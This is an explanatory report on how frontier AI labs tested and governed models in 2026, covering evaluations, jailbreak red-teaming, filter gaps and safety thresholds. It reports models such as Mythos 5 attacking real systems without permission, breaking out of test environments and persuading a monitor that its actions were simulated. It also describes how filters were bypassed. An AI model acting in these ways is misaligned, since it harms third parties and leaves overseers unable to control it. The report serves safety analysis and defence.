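AISI researchers reached similar conclusions about their own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

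Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat an attack in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. That seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking a real company.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious, and it has since added tests modelled on the incidents. In one test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their results are a poor guide to what they would do in reality. Newer models can also behave worse than older ones. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

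These rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Testers had removed such protections to measure ability, which also removed much of what restrains a model's behaviour.

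### What has changed since

All three organisations halted some of their work. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and restarted them once it had new protections. OpenAI paused research in which models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and assessed each type of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

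UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the exercises and their environments. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests.

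Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rules that the company now asks every organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and testers check this before each evaluation. Before they start, they also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. The instructions must list the allowed targets and actions and state limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear even if someone has left a connection open. If the instructions said "You do not have internet access" instead, the open connection would make that statement false, and a model might take it as evidence that whatever it finds online is part of the exercise.

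Both labs have also increased their monitoring. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI requires software to check the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

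Such monitoring can fail for the same reason the models did. Anthropic found that its live blocking system reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This is a good reason to put isolation first. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

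But isolation makes tests less realistic. An attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would if an attacker were using it. Anthropic allows exceptions to isolation, but only after working with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its limits.

Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task can be solved, since models are more likely to stray when it can't. This rule is hard to apply to some of the most informative tests. AISI didn't plant a way into Zero Energy, and nobody knows in advance whether a piece of software contains an undiscovered flaw. OpenAI has started to train its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. If that works, testers will have a new elicitation problem, because a model that has learned to give up may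 stop before showing everything it can do.

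## How does red-teaming test the protections around a model?

If a capability test shows that a model could help with serious harm, a lab can still release it, provided its safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it. Red-teamers test the safeguards by attacking them. In 2026 Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release because of its hacking ability and kept it available by invitation only. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the public instead got Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters. Anyone who defeated those filters would therefore be using the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

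### The layers of protection

Labs combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Frontier labs have committed to researching and sharing such protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). In addition to training its models to refuse, Anthropic planned four layers in 2024: access limits, live filters, later review of logs, and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

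Access limits determine who may use a model and with which filters. Anthropic lifts its biological filters for some customers whose work requires it, after vetting them manually. By February 2026, it had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and had exempted a few hundred other users. It also offered models without these filters to US officials with security clearances, on isolated government networks.

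Live filters, or classifiers, are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that would help someone make a weapon. They can stop an answer partway through because they update their score as the model writes. Labs need them because refusal training is easy to defeat. In February Anthropic wrote that effective ways to get around most current models' refusals were widely known, so without filters an attacker could get lasting help from almost any of them.

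A later review of logs can be more thorough, since no user is waiting for an answer. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Anthropic was using such checks in May 2025, but by February 2026 it had given them less priority because it had not found them useful enough to act on. This kind of review also requires a lab to keep its logs. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company promises many customers not to retain their data, and that extending this promise to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse.

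Investigators catch some misuse after release. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but investigators can miss misuse, and Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos 5.

Rapid response means fixing a jailbreak soon after someone finds it, usually by retraining the filters. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its biological filters would be available on at most 10–20% of days. By February 2026 it knew of none that had become public, but fixing the ones testers reported privately had taken longer than it had hoped. If six such jailbreaks became public in a year, fixing each in five days would leave attackers with one available for at most 30 days in total,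 while taking 30 days each time could leave them with one for half the year.

Extra layers of protection help less if they fail on the same attacks. Two filters that each miss one attack in 20 would together miss only one in 400 if their failures were unrelated. But a disguised request that gets past one AI system may also get past another, so testers have to attack the combined protections as well as each one separately.

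### Which jailbreaks matter most

Testers look for jailbreaks that are broad, reliable and easy to use. A broad, or "universal", jailbreak works on nearly every dangerous question in a field. A reliable one keeps working and leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. An easy one takes little skill, time or money.

Anthropic gives priority to jailbreaks that are universal, meaning they work across many questions, and that preserve the model's abilities. A non-expert would probably need answers to dozens of questions, and someone with a narrow jailbreak would have to find a new one for the next question. Anthropic's limited testing suggests that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, often much worse.

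This reasoning depends on how attackers would use a model. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Mowshowitz thinks one session could help substantially, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. If so, a narrow jailbreak that works for an afternoon could be enough, and a programme that mainly rewards universal ones would undervalue it. Anthropic says its filters would still reduce the risk, because they are meant to block brief requests too, but it is less confident about how much.

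### Who attacks the safeguards

A lab's own specialists know how the filters work and can attack them before release. But there are few of them, and they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the filters. Contracted experts bring knowledge the lab lacks. A virologist can tell whether an answer that got through the filters would help an attacker or just sounds confident but is wrong. Government testers can be especially good at finding jailbreaks. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's August Risk Report that AISI was much better at finding new ones than the company's other channels.

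Public contests attract far more people. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new filters. According to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000. HackerOne reports that one got through all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal jailbreak, and two with several different jailbreaks. Ten participants picked at random would probably have included none of the winners, which is a good argument for inviting many people.

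Anthropic runs a continuing reward programme, or bug bounty, through HackerOne. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions that the filters should block. Anthropic said in February that it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for narrower ones, and that more than 100 people a month took part. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on all five of its biological questions. Its programme lasted about three months and was open only to approved applicants.

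A bounty can fail if a jailbreak is worth more to a criminal buyer than to the lab. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, partly to learn whether its rewards are too low.

### Anthropic's automated attacker

Automated red-teaming uses software to generate attacks, check the model's answers and try again. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It wanted to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than those a bounty can imitate, including large teams working for governments.

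In October Anthropic announced that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submissions to the bounties it ran on its biological filters between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used the same eight questions on three successive generations of filters. Of the 24 pairs of question and filter, the system won 23 and tied one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

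The speed may be the most useful part of this result, because it lets Anthropic repeat the attack whenever it changes a filter. The score is harder to interpret, because the system could beat the best submission on every question and still miss weaknesses that other submissions exposed. It may also do worse on topics outside the eight questions. The comparison didn't include AISI, which may be a stronger competitor than the bounty hunters. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it hasn't yet published the detailed account it promised.

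Attackers can automate too. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, Anthropic (2026) says it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting.

### What a small failure rate means

Labs test their safeguards in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. An outsider can partly address this by running the same test on many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 54 models on a test of jailbreaks that seek help with biological weapons. In November 2026, attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google DeepMind's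 Gemini 4 Neon.

Both rates look low, but if every attempt were independent, the repeated-attempts formula would give a persistent attacker these chances of at least one success:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 47% |
| 20 | 44% | 72% |
| 50 | 77% | 96% |

On this calculation, Astra's lower rate delays a persistent attacker more than it stops one. An attacker would need 24 attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding against Astra, and 11 against Gemini.

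Real attempts probably aren't independent, judging by a public contest that Gray Swan held the same month. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, some perhaps because they soon gave up, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of success regardless of who sent it, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

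The simple calculation probably overstates the danger from most people. Someone without a good method may fail on every attempt, and a lab can limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts after repeated blocked requests. One success may also yield only one of the many answers an attacker needs. But the calculation understates the danger from a skilled person, who learns from each failure and can reuse a working method on the next question or share it with others.

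### The filters that were not running

A filter protects a model only where the lab has switched it on, however well it withstands attacks. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

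The Next Web reports that the cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the usual records could have noticed the failure. Access limits didn't make up for this, because outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's CB-1 threat model. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

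Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found a few that could have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review is reassuring about obvious misuse, but it relied on a model to choose which conversations staff read, and it might have missed someone who hid a project inside ordinary questions.

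Anthropic already had a check for inconsistent filters, which it described in February. It sent identical test requests to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds that host its models, to confirm that all three blocked the same content. The check didn't include the feedback platforms because Anthropic hadn't thought of them as a place where misuse could happen. Anthropic has since raised its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low", and it now considers other gaps of this kind more likely.

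A few contractors found another way around the filters on the same platforms. They exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

Mowshowitz concludes that a person who claims to have beaten the filters may well have gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. A red team that attacks only the public product would miss such routes, so it also needs a list of every place the model runs and has to check that the protections work in each. Anthropic is now building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weakened protections. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI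 or Google DeepMind has had similar gaps.

### Blocking too much

A lab could make its filters very hard to beat by blocking everything to do with biology, but then honest users would lose the model's help with the subject. Because attackers are rare, most of the questions that even an accurate filter blocks come from honest users. Suppose a million biology questions include ten from would-be attackers. A filter that caught all ten and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 legitimate questions.

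The text of a request may not show whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Similarly, security staff may need to show that an attack works to persuade colleagues to fix a flaw, and a criminal could ask a model for the same help.

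Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biological questions. When the filter triggers, the system passes the question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but said waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

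On 7 August 2026, Anthropic introduced a narrower filter. Staff had rewritten the rules defining forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. In the company's tests, the change cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

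Anthropic said the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both harmful and legitimate uses, but it didn't publish how often either filter missed harmful requests. Outsiders can therefore see how the change helped honest users, but not whether it also helped attackers.

The update did little for professional biologists, because Fable 5 still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biological filters. For these users, safety depends less on filtering and more on vetting. An attacker could apply under a false identity or steal an approved user's key, so red-teamers have to test the application process and the security of approved customers as well as the filters.

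## How does a lab set the threshold at which it must act?

A lab needs a rule for when a model requires protections like these, and the rule is easier to agree on before a model is finished and ready for release. The lab describes an ability it considers dangerous, commits to a response if a model has it, and tests for it. The hard parts are defining the ability precisely enough for a test to show whether a model has it, and keeping to that definition when a model comes close to meeting it.

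### Deciding in advance

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out this if-then idea in September 2023, the month Anthropic issued its first RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR asks a lab to decide four things in advance: which test results would make it unsafe to continue (limits), which measures it relies on to contain the danger (protections), how it will catch early signs of the danger (evaluation), and what it will do if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready (response). The response may include a pause in making models more capable. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to see whether the lab kept its word.

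Suppose tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Under METR's scheme, the lab would have to ensure that nobody could get this help from the model or steal its weights. If it couldn't block this help, it would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft of the weights, it would guard them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

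METR argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could accept the same rule. Those who expect a catastrophe get a promise that the lab will stop if tests find dangerous capabilities, and those who think the worry is premature can keep building until that happens. The lab also learns early which protections it will need, some of which could take years to develop.

METR also warned that tests might miss a danger or constantly raise false alarms, and that careful labs might slow down while careless ones carried on. It therefore suggested an escape clause for a lab that believed its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else. The lab could continue, but would have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

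OpenAI and Anthropic now both take their rivals' actions into account when setting their own safety requirements. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to meet its strictest standards regardless of what other companies did.

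### What the current thresholds cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 8 July 2026. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the document but does not appear to have published a new version. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table lists those from its September 2025 framework.

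| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain them and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help to create them | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Substitutes for scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | No separate level |
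| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or invents new attacks on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles | High: worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or could automate any AI research team at similar cost |
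| Sabotage or loss of control | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | No tracked threshold | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No tracked threshold | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical model creates a new way with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development too if the model is Critical.

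Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use the model. It applies when an organisation relies heavily on a model and gives it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the model has a moderate capacity to act independently and deceive. A lab could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic also commits to less than it recommends for the industry. For novel weapons, it recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and advise policymakers on detecting them. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because the overall danger depends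 on what every developer does.

### Turning a sentence into a test

The wording of OpenAI's High threshold for biology determines much of the test's design. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so testers know whom to recruit. The weapon must be a known one, so they can set a task with a published solution. They must compare the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so the control group can use a search engine but not a modern chatbot. But the help must also be "meaningful", and the lab has to choose a number to define that, as Anthropic did when it set the limit for Claude Opus 4 at a 2.8-fold improvement.

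The fixed comparison year keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If each of five successive models helped people 20% more than the one before, no comparison with the previous model would look alarming, but the fifth would help about 2.5 times as much as the tools people had at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Anthropic's baseline is 2023, so the two companies' uplift figures would not be directly comparable even if they ran identical trials.

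OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, describes how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI chooses proxy tests and decides in advance which scores might indicate that a model has reached it. Low scores on some of these tests can rule out the capability. If a model scores high, OpenAI looks at other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts and expensive outside evaluations, because the score alone can't establish that the model has the capability. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on everything it knows. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it.

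The company used this approach with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. In later tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that turned an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system into full control of the machine. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

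The first part of the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems without giving a number. OpenAI counted a browser and an operating system, along with Astra's benchmark results, as signs of a general ability. That reading was cautious and probably right, since an attacker needs only one system that matters. But a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems were too few.

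### What counts as doubled progress

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which a lab triples its computing power in an ordinary year, and better algorithms triple what it gets from each unit of that power, for an "effective scale-up" of 3 × 3 = 9. A year of doubled progress has to match two ordinary years. The second year's gains multiply the first year's, so this requires a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. An 18-fold scale-up would equal only about 1.3 ordinary years of progress.

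Doubling researchers' output would achieve much less. Suppose it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improved 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a year while computing power still tripled. The total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half ordinary years of progress. To reach 81-fold, or two ordinary years, with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

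Anthropic's 2026 policy originally referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress.

Progress must also be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI made a significant contribution. In July, Anthropic addressed a case that meets only the first condition. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut progress to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at the normal ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic decided that this would not count, because progress might continue at that rate instead of accelerating.

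That choice is practical because a lab can compare its progress with a historical record more easily than with an imagined world without AI. But a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic intends the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI sets its Critical level much higher on this measure. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold scale-up, a year at five times that pace would bring a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. OpenAI also counts a superhuman research agent as Critical, which could give earlier warning. A model would reach the High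 level sooner still, but in this field that level requires only stronger security.

A forecast can meet Anthropic's threshold, because the doubling can be one the company observes or one it expects. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic used this provision on 10 November, when it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Acting on a forecast gives a lab more time to prepare, which was the purpose of setting thresholds in advance. But outsiders can't rerun a forecast as they could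 a test, especially when it depends on models they have never seen.

### From fixed scores to written arguments

Anthropic's first RSP relied on tests specified in advance. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and listed the controls required at each level. In principle, a model's score determined its level and therefore which controls the company had to apply.

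Anthropic has dismantled this system in stages. From October 2024, the levels described sets of safeguards instead of models. Staff no longer had to run the tests named in the policy, but they had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one.

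Since February 2026, the levels have served mainly as labels for protections that already exist. ASL-3, for example, covers the filters, access controls, bug bounties and security measures that Anthropic uses for models with CB-1 ability. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for abilities nobody had yet seen, so for more capable models it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. For known weapons, the developer would have to argue that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

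Basing the decision on an argument rather than a fixed score lets a lab use evidence that the score leaves out. Mythos Preview did well on virology tasks but showed poor scientific judgement when experts worked with it, and a rule based only on the tasks would not have taken that into account. Arguments also remain more useful once every new model passes a test. At that point, a rule that depends on the test either has no further use or puts every model over the threshold.

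Outsiders can no longer check the conclusion by comparing two numbers, as they could with Opus 4's uplift and its limit, because no figure defines a "strong" argument. Fixed scores were never fully objective, since the lab chose the task, the marking scheme and the pass mark. But once the lab had published these, it could not change them unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

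Anthropic already faced this problem in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the AI research threshold. It decided that the model had not, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. That was a sensible way to handle a close call, because the protection no longer depended on getting the answer right. This approach works only when the required response is easy enough to carry out early, and a report is much less of a burden than a delay.

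### Thresholds that change as models approach them

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable attackers, such as teams with expert support. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. In Anthropic's example, a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. With the model, the team could complete the whole project, from design to release, without that specialist.

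This is a stricter test of the model's help. A model that halved the time a team needed would help significantly but would not replace the missing specialist. The new definition also covers a broader range of weapons. It includes those with effects comparable to the Covid-19 pandemic's, while the old threshold concerned weapons far more destructive than that. Anthropic said it made the revision because the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

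Given the timing, a less charitable explanation is that labs move thresholds when their models get close to them. The month after the revision, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the new threshold, while acknowledging that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold it had just replaced used nearly the same words. Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold either, because that threshold required greater destruction, but the decision would have been harder to defend.

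Anthropic can reasonably answer that its May revision largely put an existing interpretation into writing. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April, it already read the old threshold as requiring help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. People also learn most about what a threshold should mean when they have to apply it to a real model. But both the interpretation and the revision came when models were near the threshold, which is when METR's scheme was supposed to hold a lab to its earlier decision. Anthropic could make the charge easier to assess by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording.

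Labs had revised their thresholds before. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. It had decided that the ability, at the level it first chose, did not need ASL-3 protections. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who was glad that the company had updated the document but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". A revision does not always free a lab from having to act, however. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and still announced in November that it had met the threshold.

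A lab can also set a threshold without specifying the safeguards that a model crossing it will need. OpenAI's framework lists no safeguards for Critical models, and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out this gap. OpenAI then had to work out much of what Astra needed after the model was finished, between early August and its release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the revised framework would bring together safeguards for training and release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing document dated back to 2023.

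### Why hacking has a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic

The RSP does not explain why it has no threshold for hacking. Part of the reason may be its definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Cyberattacks may fall short of that because companies usually recover from them, whereas a pandemic can't be undone. Anthropic also describes the RSP as only one part of its safety work, and it kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability, though no threshold required it to.

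OpenAI tracks a danger if it meets five conditions. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, the ability behind it must be measurable, and the threat must be serious enough to meet the company's definition. The harm must also be impossible with older tools at the same scale or cost, and it must be immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI judged that hacking met all five. It now covers persuasion in its rules for using its products. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this approach covers only specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure. A new kind of harm might not meet the conditions until it had happened.

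Legal requirements have partly filled the gap. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators covers manipulation and loss of control, and it defines an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI has set no detailed levels for manipulation, and it calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory. Its top level for hacking repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, although the official threshold for severe harm is far lower.

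OpenAI tracks hacking partly because a model that can break through isolation and monitoring could stop a lab from detecting or controlling any other danger. That reason applies equally to Anthropic. The Hugging Face break-in showed that models could already get out of a test environment. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers some of this risk, but only for models that people rely on heavily and give extensive access. A model confined to a test would not qualify, however good it was at escaping. With a hacking threshold, Anthropic's staff would know what isolation such a model needed before testing it.

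### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so lagging behind other companies explains only part of the low scores.

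Almost none of the companies specified which abilities would make them pause development, searched systematically for unknown risks, or stated in numbers how much risk they would accept. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The rewrite still sets no numerical limit on risk, and Anthropic's recommendations depend on whether a catastrophe becomes "significantly" more likely. OpenAI specifies how many deaths would count as severe harm, but not what probability of causing them would be too high.

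## How does a test result reach the decision to release a model?

Specialists write up what the test results mean, and executives decide what to do about them, including whether to release the model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who run the tests can argue against a release, but neither company's framework gives them a veto.

### Who decides and who advises

Under Anthropic's RSP, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. Afterwards they send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term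 Benefit Trust.

An employee who objects therefore can't block a decision, but the board should see the objection. At least 200 employees also get the unredacted report, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. In a marginal risk argument, Anthropic claims that its own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This argument would be easy to abuse. If five companies each sold a model that could help with a biological weapon, each could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the danger, and all five models would stay on sale. The extra approval makes the argument harder to use, but somebody still has to judge whether it played a "major" role.

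The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy a model, checks major contracts against the policy, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. Since a Risk Report needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive, either could presumably block it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and an officer who refused to sign would be opposing the head of the company.

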